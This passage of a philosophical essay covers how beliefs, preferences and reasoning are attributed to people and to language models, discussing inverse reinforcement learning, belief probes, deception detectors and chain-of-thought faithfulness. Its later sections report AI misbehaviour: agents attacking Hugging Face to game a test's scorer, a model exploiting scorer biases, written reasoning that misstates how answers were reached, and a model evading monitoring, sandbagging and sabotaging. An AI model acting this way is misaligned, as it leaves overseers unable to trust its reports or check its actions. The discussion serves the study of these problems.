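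The effect on belief in the principles themselves is less clear. Korman and Locke say that the proton supports Jack's belief only together with the claim that protons leave streaks, and he can no longer rely on his tendency to assume that claim. Moral reasoning seems to have the same structure. The fact that a remark would hurt someone only supports the conclusion that it would be wrong when combined with the principle that hurting people is wrong. If we accept that principle because of something unconnected with right and wrong, we may be in Jack's position.

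Modus ponens doesn't seem to need a linking claim. In an 1895 dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't draw the conclusion until Achilles adds another premise, that if those premises are true, so is the conclusion. The tortoise accepts this too but asks for another, and so on without end. At some point one has to draw the conclusion without adding another premise. Logic is therefore better protected than ethics against this kind of challenge. But someone who asks why she believes that modus ponens is valid may find only that it seems obvious, and this is a good reason only if what seems obvious in logic tends to be true.

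A reliabilist will say that it doesn't matter whether correctness explains Leila's beliefs, as long as her way of forming them reliably leads to the truth. On a related view, which Korman and Locke criticize, a belief is in good standing if one is entitled to think it *safe*, meaning that one couldn't easily have been mistaken. Our belief in modus ponens looks very safe, because modus ponens couldn't have been invalid and human beings could hardly have managed without it.

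Korman and Locke reply with the case of Fred, who believes Fermat's Last Theorem because he remembers a mathematician friend telling him that somebody had proved it. He then learns that the person who told him actually belonged to the Fermat Society, a group of Fermat's descendants who know no mathematics and spread the story to profit from it. The society always convinces the people it targets, and it chose Fred because he likes to impress people with mathematical trivia. The theorem couldn't have been false, and Fred couldn't easily have failed to hear and believe it. His belief is therefore safe, but he should give it up.

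We could amend the safety view to ask whether Fred's method would also have given him true beliefs about similar questions, but the answer depends on how we describe the method. "Believing people who know no mathematics" is a bad method, but "believing the Fermat Society about this theorem" can't produce a false belief. The pupil who carries digits is in a better position than Fred, because his one habit gives correct answers to countless sums, and he can check some of them with counters.

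Jack's case is a more serious problem for the claim that reliability is enough. Protons do leave streaks in cloud chambers, so Jack's tendency is reliable, but he now has a reason to doubt it. The reliabilist could better reply that reliable dispositions are enough as long as one has no good reason to distrust them. The fact that dispositions explain one's beliefs isn't such a reason, since Jack's belief had the same kind of explanation before he was disturbed to learn where his disposition came from.

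### Selection and learning

Suppose some of our distant ancestors saw two wolves go into a thicket and one come out, and concluded that one was still there, while others drew no conclusion and walked in. If the two groups started out equal in number, and 99% of the first and 98% of the second survived each such day, then after a hundred of those days the first group would outnumber the second by almost three to one. If their children reasoned as they did, the habit would spread.

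Part of the explanation is that the conclusion was usually true. If wolves had regularly vanished inside thickets, people who worried about the second wolf would have gained nothing. Correctness, in the sense of truth, therefore comes at the start of the chain that leads to the disposition, as the lesson did at Hill School. One could suspect that the teacher's belief in the method fully explains why the pupil carries, but in the wolf case nobody needs to have believed that the reasoning was correct.

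Lewis considered this explanation in 1947. In 1960 he added the objection that selection favours useful responses, but making a response more useful could never turn it into an insight. He argued that we might survive as well as we do by reasoning, or better, if we enjoyed only what was good for us and felt aversion only to what was dangerous, in exact proportion to the benefit or danger.

He is right that a disposition can be useful without producing true beliefs. If one rustle in fifty is a snake, someone who thinks "snake" at every rustle will be wrong 98% of the time but may live longer than a neighbour who waits to see. So we can't assume that selection made a disposition reliable. The assumption is more plausible for habits that people apply to things as different as wolves, children, stones and days, since a habit that gave false results about all of these would make survival hard.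 It is least plausible for subjects like metaphysics, where mistakes rarely affected survival.

Learning raises a similar problem. A man who has often found fire where he saw smoke will come to expect fire when he sees smoke. Lewis doesn't count this as inference, because the same process taught people to expect all swans to be white. He thinks inference begins when someone asks what smoke is and finds out how it is connected with fire. But the process can also correct the mistakes it produces. People who had seen black swans stopped expecting every swan to be white, and may have become more careful about generalizing about other birds.

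Learning also explains why a particular person has a habit of reasoning, which selection may not. The philosopher Elliott Sober imagines a room that only children who can read at a certain level may enter. The admission rule explains why everybody in the room can read, but not why any one of them can. On this view, the wolves explain why most people now have a certain habit of reasoning, but not why Leila has it. When a teacher's corrections change how a boy adds, his mistakes help to explain his habit.

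The more general objection is that all these explanations are circular. We know about natural selection only by inference, so Lewis thinks we can't use it to show that inference is trustworthy. Nagel agrees that an evolutionary story can't be our basic ground for trusting reason, because we have to trust reason to accept the story.

Joshua Schechter, who has written since 2010 on the reliability of our logical beliefs, avoids this objection because he wants to explain how human beings came to be reliable about logic, not to persuade someone who doubts that they are. He can therefore use logic in his explanation. He distinguishes the question of how our capacity for deduction works, such that it is reliable, from the question of how we came to have a reliable capacity. A description of people's dispositions would answer much of the first question. Natural selection could help answer the second,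 if reasoning reliably was an advantage.

Even a complete answer to both questions wouldn't explain why anyone *ought* to reason in these ways. A school might reward pupils for never carrying when they add. Most of them would soon write 62 for 27 + 45, and the explanation would have the same form as at an ordinary school, where pupils also keep a habit because it leads to answers that earn rewards. Nobody would infer that the first school's pupils ought to add that way. At the ordinary school, the truth of the answers helps explain the habit because the teachers reward true answers. But the natural answer to why a pupil ought to carry is that carrying gives the right total, and this would be just as good a reason if he had picked up the habit by accident.

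## Attributing beliefs and goals when the reasoning is only partly known

Knowing whether an agent's reasoning is correct is redundant only for someone who already knows the agent's reasoning disposition. A teacher who knows that a pupil carries when he adds can predict what he will write for 27 + 45 without asking whether carrying is correct. But teachers usually have to work out a pupil's habits from a few answers, and knowing whether those answers were right can help a good deal.

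In the earlier class, where half the children carry and half never do, one right answer on a random sum raises the probability that a child carries from 0.5 to about 0.65. Two in a row raise it to 0.77, and five raise it to 0.95.

A teacher who can see the sums can do better than this. If the child writes 72 for 27 + 45, she knows that the child carries, because children who don't carry write 62. If the child writes 68 for 23 + 45, the answer is also correct, but she can't tell whether the child carries, because both kinds of child write 68. Once she has seen the sum and the answer, being told that the answer is right adds nothing, since she can work that out herself.

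The answer 72 settles the matter only because she is considering two habits. Suppose a third of the class carry properly, a third never carry, and a third always carry, even when the units add up to less than ten. Then a child who writes 72 is equally likely to carry properly or to always carry, and she needs 23 + 45 after all, because a child who always carries will answer 78.

She may also assume, before seeing any answers, that a new pupil probably adds correctly. If nine in ten children his age carry and the rest never do, she should be 90% confident that he will write 72. But this assumption affects her prediction only as an estimate of his disposition. It doesn't cause him to write 72, and she would drop it if she found out that he never carries. Davidson held that we can't attribute beliefs to anyone without an assumption of this kind, but it can be useful even if he was wrong.

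### Preferences and mistakes

It is harder to work out what people want, because their choices depend both on what they want and on how well they choose. Suppose Nora passes two bakeries on her way home, one on the left of the street and one on the right, and goes to the left one on 88% of days. A common model of such choices is

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−bd)).

Here d is how much more she values the left bakery, say in pounds, and b is how rationally she chooses. If b is 0, she is equally likely to pick either bakery. The larger b is, the more reliably she picks the bakery she prefers, and if b is negative, she tends to pick the one she likes less.

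Her 88% tells us only that bd is about 2, since the natural logarithm of 0.88/0.12 is 1.99. Many pairs of values fit this equally well:

| b | d | What this implies about Nora |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | She prefers the left bakery by £2 and is rather careless |
| 4 | 0.5 | She prefers the left bakery by 50p and is careful |
| −1 | −2 | She prefers the right bakery by £2 and tends to choose against her own preference |

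Watching her for another year wouldn't help, because every pair predicts the same 88%. But the pairs have different implications for other questions. Someone who wants to bring her a bun she will like should go to the left bakery if b is positive and to the right one if b is negative. To work out how much extra she would pay for it, they also need the size of d.

Another choice can help us estimate b. Suppose a shop sells two identical loaves, one of them £1 cheaper, and Nora takes the cheaper one 73% of the time. If the difference in value to her is 1, then b is about 1, since the logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is 0.99. If b is the same for bakeries as for loaves, then d is 2, so she prefers the left bakery by £2 and is rather careless.

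This assumes that b is the same for both choices, which it wouldn't be if Nora paid much more attention to cakes than to bread. It also assumes that she would rather keep her pound. If she wanted to be rid of it, the difference in value would be −1, b would be −1, and she would prefer the bakery on the right. Given the same b, the two choices alone show only that she cares twice as much about the bakeries as about the loaves. To find out which bakery she prefers, we have to know already what she wants in some other case.

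We know largely from what people do and say that most of them would rather keep their money. That inference assumes that they mostly do what they want and say what they think.

We can still predict that Nora will probably turn left tomorrow. If her disposition is only a tendency to turn left on 88% of days, we already know it. But that tendency does little to explain why she turns left, because it only restates how often she does. A better explanation would mention a preference and a degree of care, and we can't tell from her walks past the bakeries how much of her behaviour to attribute to each.

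### Why simplicity isn't enough

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the simplest account of everything Nora does wouldn't separate her preferences from her mistakes. They are interested in inverse reinforcement learning, in which machines learn what people want by watching them.

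They divide a person into two parts. A *reward function* gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person values it. A *planner* turns a reward function into choices, well or badly, so it includes all the person's biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person if together they produce exactly what the person does. The argument assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help.

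Without further assumptions, a person's behavior is compatible with any reward function, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and does what the person does. A machine that acted on its best guess about the reward function couldn't rule out causing at least half the worst loss it could cause, judged by the person's own standards.

To measure simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann use the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. On this measure, some absurd accounts of a person do very well:

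- The person wants nothing, and the planner is just a list of what the person does.
- The person always takes the most rewarding action, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for everything else. A man who slips on the ice therefore wanted to slip.
- The person always takes the least rewarding action, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for everything else.

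All of these accounts are only slightly longer than a description of the person's behaviour. No account that fits the behaviour can be much shorter than the description, because one can calculate the behaviour from the account.

Just as Nora might choose against her own preference, a person might choose against all of their preferences. To describe such a person, we can start with whichever account seems most sensible, reverse every reward, and have the planner reverse them back before it chooses. The new account makes all the same predictions and takes only a few more symbols to write, but it implies that the person hates everything we thought they loved.

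How long a program is depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single character. The results hold only for languages that can express operations like "reverse the sign" briefly, as any ordinary language can. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is *longer* than the absurd ones. It would have to include, for example, how far an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of somebody's social security number, changes what they will pay for things, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even without this conjecture, the argument about reversed rewards shows that simplicity alone can't identify the sensible account.

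They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and they compare this to Hume's point that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is". The comparison is a little misleading, because "People mostly choose what they prefer" is a claim about how people choose, not how they ought to, and it could be false. But we can't learn whether it's true from behaviour alone. Hempel's premise that the agent was rational has the same problem. It gave him difficulty with Bismarck because there was no separate record of what Bismarck thought of the alternatives.

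Researchers have tried to infer people's biases together with their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann mention 2015 work in which Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman looked for particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann find more promise in a paper submitted to a 2019 conference, *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, which allows the planner to take many forms. It relies on assuming that the planner is close to rational, or on training the planner with examples where the answer is known. With Nora, we could likewise assume that b is positive and not too far from some ordinary value, or look at a choice where we already knew what she wanted. Such methods may work well in practice, but they still use an assumption about rationality.

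### The intentional stance

Dennett's *intentional stance* supplies such an assumption for any system. Taking this stance means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent, one that does what makes sense given its beliefs and desires. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that people who work with AI do this all the time. For example, a programmer may say that Google's model Gemini is confused because it thinks he is using a different software tool. He then tells it which tool he is using, and this often works. Smith et al. describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two often lets one guess the third.

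Dennett thinks that a system has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well, and that there is no further fact to discover. Somebody who takes this stance would never conclude that Nora secretly prefers the bakery on the right, because that would make her irrational nearly every day for no reason. On Dennett's view, we miss nothing by ignoring that possibility. But the stance doesn't always single out one belief. In an example from Smith and colleagues, somebody arrives at the office without a keycard and says that it is at home. This person might believe that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface. Several such beliefs would predict the same behaviour, and there may be no truth about which of them the person has.

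Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply views of this kind to *language agents*. A language model is a program trained to produce text, and a language agent is a larger program that uses one to make plans and keeps files of its observations and goals. In 2023 Park and colleagues put a group of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what they would like to do there. It would be very hard to explain what those conversations had in common without attributing this goal to the agent, so an interpreter in the tradition of Davidson or Dennett should say that the agent wanted to hold a party.

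Dispositionalism, the view that to have a belief or desire is to have suitable dispositions, leads to the same result. On Robert Stalnaker's version, you desire something if you are disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if your beliefs were true. You believe something if you are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents have beliefs and desires on every viable theory of this type that doesn't also require conscious experience. Schwitzgebel's theory does include dispositions to have conscious experiences, and on his view an agent without them could be at most a borderline believer.

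Stalnaker's definitions connect desires with what would succeed in satisfying them, though they don't mention rationality. Someone who regularly acted in ways that defeated a desire wouldn't count as having it, much as Malcolm thought that a man who won't climb the ladder, with nothing to stop him, doesn't really want his hat. So this account of desire already contains the assumption that an observer of Nora needs. But it still allows different combinations of belief and desire to explain the same action. If an agent in Smallville walks to the café, it may want to meet a neighbour and believe that he is there, or want to avoid him and believe that he is at home.

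In Smallville we can settle this by reading the agent's files, which record its goals and observations in English. That makes language agents an unusually easy case, provided the files guide what the agents do. A language model by itself has no such files. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask both what language models represent internally and how they are disposed to act, and argue that the models satisfy key conditions of several theories of representation. But a system can represent that it is raining without believing it, for instance while writing a story.

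### Accuracy as a test for belief

One can often find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by letting her choose between a dollar if the first happens and a dollar if the second does. A language model can't receive a dollar, and it may not want one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, conclude that we should look for a model's beliefs inside it, where we can inspect and change every number. They propose four requirements that an internal representation must meet, to some degree, to count as a belief:

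- *Accuracy.* It is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer.
- *Coherence.* It doesn't change when we rephrase a sentence, and it treats a sentence and its negation as opposites.
- *Uniformity.* We can read it in the same way whether the subject is cities or numbers.
- *Use.* The model uses it in deciding what to write.

Although people have plenty of false beliefs, the main reason to require accuracy is that we want a model's beliefs to help explain why it performs so well, and true beliefs do this best. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring the beliefs to be *reasonable* instead, which they admit might appeal more to a philosopher. But it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the good text on the internet, and reasonable beliefs explain its performance less well. Renzo's brother, who misread the timetable and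 caught the train, illustrates this last point.

They compare their requirement to the principle of charity and limit it in a similar way. A linguist trying to work out what Mara means by "tova" starts by assuming that she is right about the weather, not about monetary policy. Likewise, they require the model to be accurate only on settled questions whose answers it should have learned in training.

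Accuracy therefore helps an observer find the representation that guides the model, just as the right answers helped the teacher. But that doesn't mean accuracy explains any particular thing the model writes. If a model represented Lyon as the capital of France and used that representation, it would write "Lyon" as readily as a model with the correct representation writes "Paris".

A *probe* is a small program trained to tell from a model's internal state whether a sentence is true. Its accuracy is strong evidence that it detects truth only if the test sentences are well chosen. Azaria and Mitchell's probes did very well on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France", but their data contained no negative sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when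 they trained the probes on other negative sentences. The probes had found something that gave the same results as a general representation of truth on the original sentences but not on the negative ones.

One can test for coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent model's probabilities for the two should add up to 1. However, a representation of what most people in the West believe could be nearly as coherent as a representation of what is true. So neither accuracy nor coherence is enough by itself to identify the representation of what is true.

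Requiring accuracy also causes trouble if a model is trained on carefully chosen falsehoods, since its beliefs might then be mostly wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reasonableness might be a better test for such a model. They would still start with true beliefs, and hope that a method that detects those will later detect false ones too.

### Logging thoughts

Interpreting a model involves finding out its goals as well as what it represents as true. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that it matters a great deal whether a system represents a war as something that has happened or as something to bring about. He wants researchers to work towards *thought logging*, a method that would list a system's beliefs, goals and similar attitudes as they change. The log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence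 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

Davidson's interpreter had only a speaker's behaviour as evidence. In David Lewis's version, the interpreter knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to work out from them what Karl believes, desires and means. Nobody could know that much about a human being, but Chalmers thinks we can come close with an AI system, since we can record what it computes and see what it would do under other conditions.

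Even with complete knowledge of this kind, we would still need a theory that connects computations with attitudes. Most such theories rely on what a state carries information about, how the system uses the state, or both. On a standard principle about use, a system desires something roughly when it acts in a way that will bring that thing about if its beliefs are true. This is Stalnaker's idea again, so adopting the theory means assuming that the system's actions suit its desires, however much we know about the mechanism.

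Knowing the mechanism could still help. Suppose Nora were a robot and we found that she went to the right-hand bakery only when her camera misread a sign. We could then attribute those visits to mistakes rather than to an occasional taste for something different. It is less clear that we could discover that *all* her preferences were the opposite of what they seemed. If we found a number that her choices tended to increase, we could say that she was trying to reduce it and doing so very badly, but it is hard to see what would make that description correct.

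Chalmers also suggests logging a system's *reasons*, perhaps by recording a link wherever one attitude plays a substantial role in forming another. Deviant causal chains would be a problem for this method. Omar's thought that the stamp was red played a substantial role in his coming to believe that he hadn't got the job, so his log could contain the same link as Leila's. To distinguish the two cases, the log would have to record which disposition produced the belief, and perhaps that Omar's disposition also made him believe his car wouldn't start.

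Chalmers expects thought logging to take decades to develop. There is no complete theory of what gives a state its content, and a system may have infinitely many beliefs.

### Labelling deception

The difficulty of attributing beliefs and goals already causes practical problems. Many researchers want to build a detector for deception by AI systems. To test one, they need examples that they know to be deceptive and others that they know to be honest. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. Whether an example counts as deceptive therefore depends on what the system believes and what it is trying to do, and often we know neither. Smith and colleagues discuss several other possible explanations for a model saying something false.

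Behaviour that looks like deception may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to make its owner think it needs to go out, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. One could test this by seeing whether the dog changes its behaviour when its owner is obviously sceptical. Similarly, researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to any user called Alice, but the model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

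The system may be role-playing. One published test gives the model the role of a secret service agent guarding a facility where something has gone wrong, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but wrote the reply as a scene from a story, describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. The test counts this as dishonest. But novelists aren't lying when their characters lie, and when the researchers told Gemini that it could stop role-playing, it almost always said what it really was.

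The instructions may instead have changed what the system believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They think Gemini may really have come to believe it was Qwen, in which case it was honest but wrong.

We can try to find out what a model believes by asking it the same question in a setting where it has no motive to lie. This assumes that the model has the same belief in both settings, just as using Nora's choice of loaf to interpret her choice of bakery assumed that b was the same in both choices. The assumption is usually safe with people, who still know their own names after being given new instructions, but the Qwen case suggests that it isn't safe with models.

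It is also easier to guess what animals want. If a dog approaches unattended food, it is probably hungry, and we can infer its beliefs from what it does next. Nobody has a comparable set of likely motives for language models. We can also compare a person's words with their actions. Someone who says the ice is safe but walks round the pond shows that they don't believe it, whereas a model that only converses has no actions to compare with its words. Some models write out their reasoning and include an intention to deceive, which makes labelling easier if that text accurately reflects how they reach their answers.

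Smith and colleagues ask only for examples we can be reasonably confident about, so it is no objection to them that we call people liars without first proving what they believed. It is more awkward for them that they largely accept Dennett's view of belief. On that view, if two accounts of a model predict its behaviour equally well in every situation, and it is a deceiver on only one of them, there may be no fact about whether it deceived anyone, and more careful labelling wouldn't help.

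Systems that act, for example by writing and running software, may be easier to interpret than ones that only talk. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) considers why OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security test in July. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, concluded that the agents did this to understand how the test's scoring program worked. The evidence included transcripts, 7% of which turned out to be spoofed, and the order of events. Greenblatt's summary (2026), which has the same title as the report, says that the agents had a universal way of cheating within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

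### Training a system to report what it believes

Developers might not have to infer a system's beliefs if they could train it to report them honestly. This would be most useful where the system knows something that they can't check. Researchers call the problem of training a system to do this *eliciting latent knowledge*. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically and prove that a large class of training methods can't guarantee success.

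They define an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable, and a truthful answer as a true one. Suppose a football referee relies on a linesman who is right 99% of the time. If the linesman is wrong and the referee follows him, the decision is honest but not truthful. But if a system is capable enough and has enough information to identify the right answer, its honest answers are exactly its truthful ones. It therefore seems promising to reward true answers in the hope that the system will be honest.

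A problem arises when the people giving the rewards can't judge the answers. Suppose a software engineer marks a system's verdicts on pieces of code and rewards the ones she approves. If she makes mistakes that the system could learn to predict, then any system that does as well as possible under all conditions will give the verdicts she would approve, even when it believes they are wrong.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that even if the engineer makes no mistakes during training, a training method that doesn't favour either of two equally well-performing systems may produce one that imitates her. Suppose that subtler flaws in the code would fool her later. During training, a system that says what it believes about the code and a system that predicts what she would say still earn exactly the same score. Similarly, if a teacher sets only sums like 23 + 45, which need no carrying, pupils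 who can't carry get the same marks as pupils who can.

The proof assumes that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, that each question clearly refers to one of them, and that the system is never wrong about what it observes. It also assumes that the system has a definite model of the world, so its beliefs are clear. These assumptions mostly make the developers' task easier, and dropping them is unlikely to help. A more important assumption is that the training method doesn't favour any system over others that would earn the same reward. Real methods do, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely a bad outcome is. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its result, which is that no method relying only on feedback about behaviour is *certain* to produce an honest system. A method might favour honesty because imitating the engineer requires a model of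 her as well as of the code, or because the developers also check the system's internal states.

With Nora, we couldn't tell a preference from a mistake even if we knew everything she would do outside the bakeries. The two systems trained on code, however, would behave differently when a flaw fools the engineer, so such a flaw would separate them as 27 + 45 separates the pupils. Developers can use such a flaw only if they know about it, but they could plant some without telling the engineer. This would expose a system that had learned to imitate the engineer, but not one that had learned to imitate the people who planted the flaws.

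## What experiments show about how language models reach their answers

Researchers can study how a language model reaches its answers much as a teacher studies how a pupil adds, by setting more problems and following the work. They can also change the numbers the model computes and ask the same question again, or train two copies that differ in only one respect, so they can test some cases that philosophers have had to imagine.

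In these experiments, correctness means either that an answer is true or that some steps conform to a rule. None of the experiments tests whether what a model ought to conclude has any effect on what it does conclude, because nobody knows how to vary what a model ought to conclude while keeping everything else the same.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. A single artificial neuron usually has many unrelated roles, so they trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made up of 30 million "features". A feature often becomes active for one recognizable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For a given question, they graphed which features influence which, and they checked such graphs by suppressing or swapping features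 in the original model.

When someone asks for 36 + 59, the model writes 95, which it computes by two routes at once. One route combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to estimate the sum as "near 92". The other uses only the last digits and a memorized table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

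The method the model used is unusual but quite good. Different numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so the last digit picks out the right sum whenever the estimate is off by less than five. Carrying, the method the model described, is good too. Both methods conform to the rules of addition, so correctness in that sense can't settle why the model gave this answer, the narrowest of the five explananda, and we have to look at the mechanism. Correctness does help explain why the two methods give the same answer, just as it seemed to explain why three children with different methods all wrote 72.

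Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and to explain addition by different processes, and that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. So the model need not have been lying. A boy with his own way of adding might also repeat the explanation his teacher gave the class.

The two routes are general dispositions that also operate outside this sum. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it has to work out the year from the volume number. The model writes 1995, but it wrote 1998 when the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9. So this disposition, like magnetism, has more than one kind of effect.

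Another of their experiments comes closer to directly testing whether truth affects a single answer. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", partly through features for Texas. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated the ones for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". Dallas isn't in California, so the answer was false, but the step from a state to its capital worked as before. The answer was determined by what the model represented and its habit of passing from states to capitals, and the truth of the representation made no further difference. Someone who explains answers by dispositions would expect this result, but it concerns only one answer and doesn't explain why the model usually represents Dallas as being in Texas.

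The same method can sometimes distinguish a goal from a reflex. Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the programs that score its answers, one of which favored chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features representing the scorers' biases contributed only weakly to this answer. Most of the contribution came from features that are active for any recipe, so the model had apparently acquired a habit of mentioning chocolate as well as a general tendency to exploit the scorers' biases. Still, suppressing the weak contribution changed the answer to "vegetables".

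These graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The substitute network only approximates the model, and the graphs don't show what determines which earlier words the model attends to. So the results show that a model can reach a right answer by one sound method while describing another, but not how often this happens.

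### What the written reasoning leaves out

The model wrote about carrying the 1 after it had answered, so what it wrote can't have produced the answer. A chain of thought could produce the answer, because it is text the model writes as its reasoning before answering. Lindsey and colleagues compared three chains of thought. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph shows that it worked this out from the square root of 64, as it had written. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph shows no sign of a calculation.

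The last case involved the same cosine, but the user said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The final step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The model divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which made the answer match the user's. (With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.76.) When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new number. When they made suggestions about the square root, it ended at the right answer every time, after some wavering.

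This bears on the difference between holding a belief for a reason and merely being caused to hold it. Multiplying 0.8 by 5 does give 4, so that step conforms to the rules of arithmetic. But the model worked back from the suggested 4 to get 0.8, while a reader of its text would think it had calculated the 4 from the 0.8. The researchers could distinguish the cosine case from the square root case by seeing what the model wrote when the suggestion changed, without having to decide which steps it ought to have taken.

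Larger tests usually put a cue in the question, such as a remark that favours one of the options, and check whether the model mentions it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, did this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They compared ordinary language models with "reasoning models", which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. When a cue influenced the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the corresponding model without this training.

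Suppose that a cue influences half of a model's answers, and that the model never mentions a cue that had no influence. If DeepSeek-R1 doesn't mention the cue, the probability that the cue influenced its answer falls from 50% to 29%. With the other model it falls only to 48%, so an observer learns almost nothing when that model doesn't mention the cue. Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning matches the process behind the answer, and Chua and Evans stress that they measured only one aspect of it.

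A later result makes it harder to interpret a model's failure to mention a hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Perhaps a model given a helpful hint can write a sound argument for the answer, so nothing seems to be missing. If so, an observer is most likely to overlook a hidden influence when the answer is right and the written steps are valid.

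The problem also arises without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions and looked for inconsistencies. Suppose a model gives a careful argument that the Rhine is longer than the Elbe, and on another occasion gives an equally careful argument that the Elbe is longer than the Rhine. At least one argument is wrong, and if the model answers yes to whichever question it gets, perhaps neither argument produced the answer. Reasoning models did better on this test too, but they weren't entirely faithful. Other researchers have cut a Claude model's reasoning short or added mistakes to it to see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* reviews these studies and reports that faithfulness varies with the task as well as the model.

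All these tests are designed to find out why a model gave a particular answer, and whether it did so for the reasons it wrote down. They mostly measure whether a description of the model's reasoning is true, which depends on the model's dispositions, rather than whether the answer is correct. A chain of thought could be completely accurate in this sense even if the inference it describes is terrible.

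A model's written reasoning could also be accurate but leave out the most important factor. For this reason, *Lie to Me* distinguishes faithfulness from *monitorability*, roughly how well an observer can detect what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. Developers care about monitorability because they use this reasoning to look for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected.

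OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to hide what it was doing, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside text that seems to be about something else. The newest measurements suggest that the improvement Chua and Evans found in early reasoning models may not continue as models become more capable, though they don't show that Astra usually misrepresents how it reaches its answers.

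A model may also do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next piece of text. Several safety experts told the magazine they were worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Observers would then have to rely on the model's behaviour and on methods like the feature graphs.

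### Training a model on the wrong steps

The written steps might contribute to a model's success even if they don't accurately describe how the model works. Researchers can test this by training one model on correct steps and another on steps unrelated to the problem. With commercial models, it is hard to say what a correct step is because they write pages of ordinary language, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used mazes in *Beyond Semantics*.

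Each maze is a 30 by 30 grid, and the task is to find a path from one cell to another without crossing a wall. A standard search algorithm called A* solves such mazes. It keeps a list of cells to explore, repeatedly picks the one with the lowest total of distance already travelled and estimated distance left, and adds that cell's neighbours to the list. The researchers recorded each of these operations as a line of text, producing a *trace* of the search. They then trained small language models from scratch, with about 380 million parameters each, on 500,000 mazes with their traces and final paths. A program could check whether every line of a model's trace was a legal step of A*.

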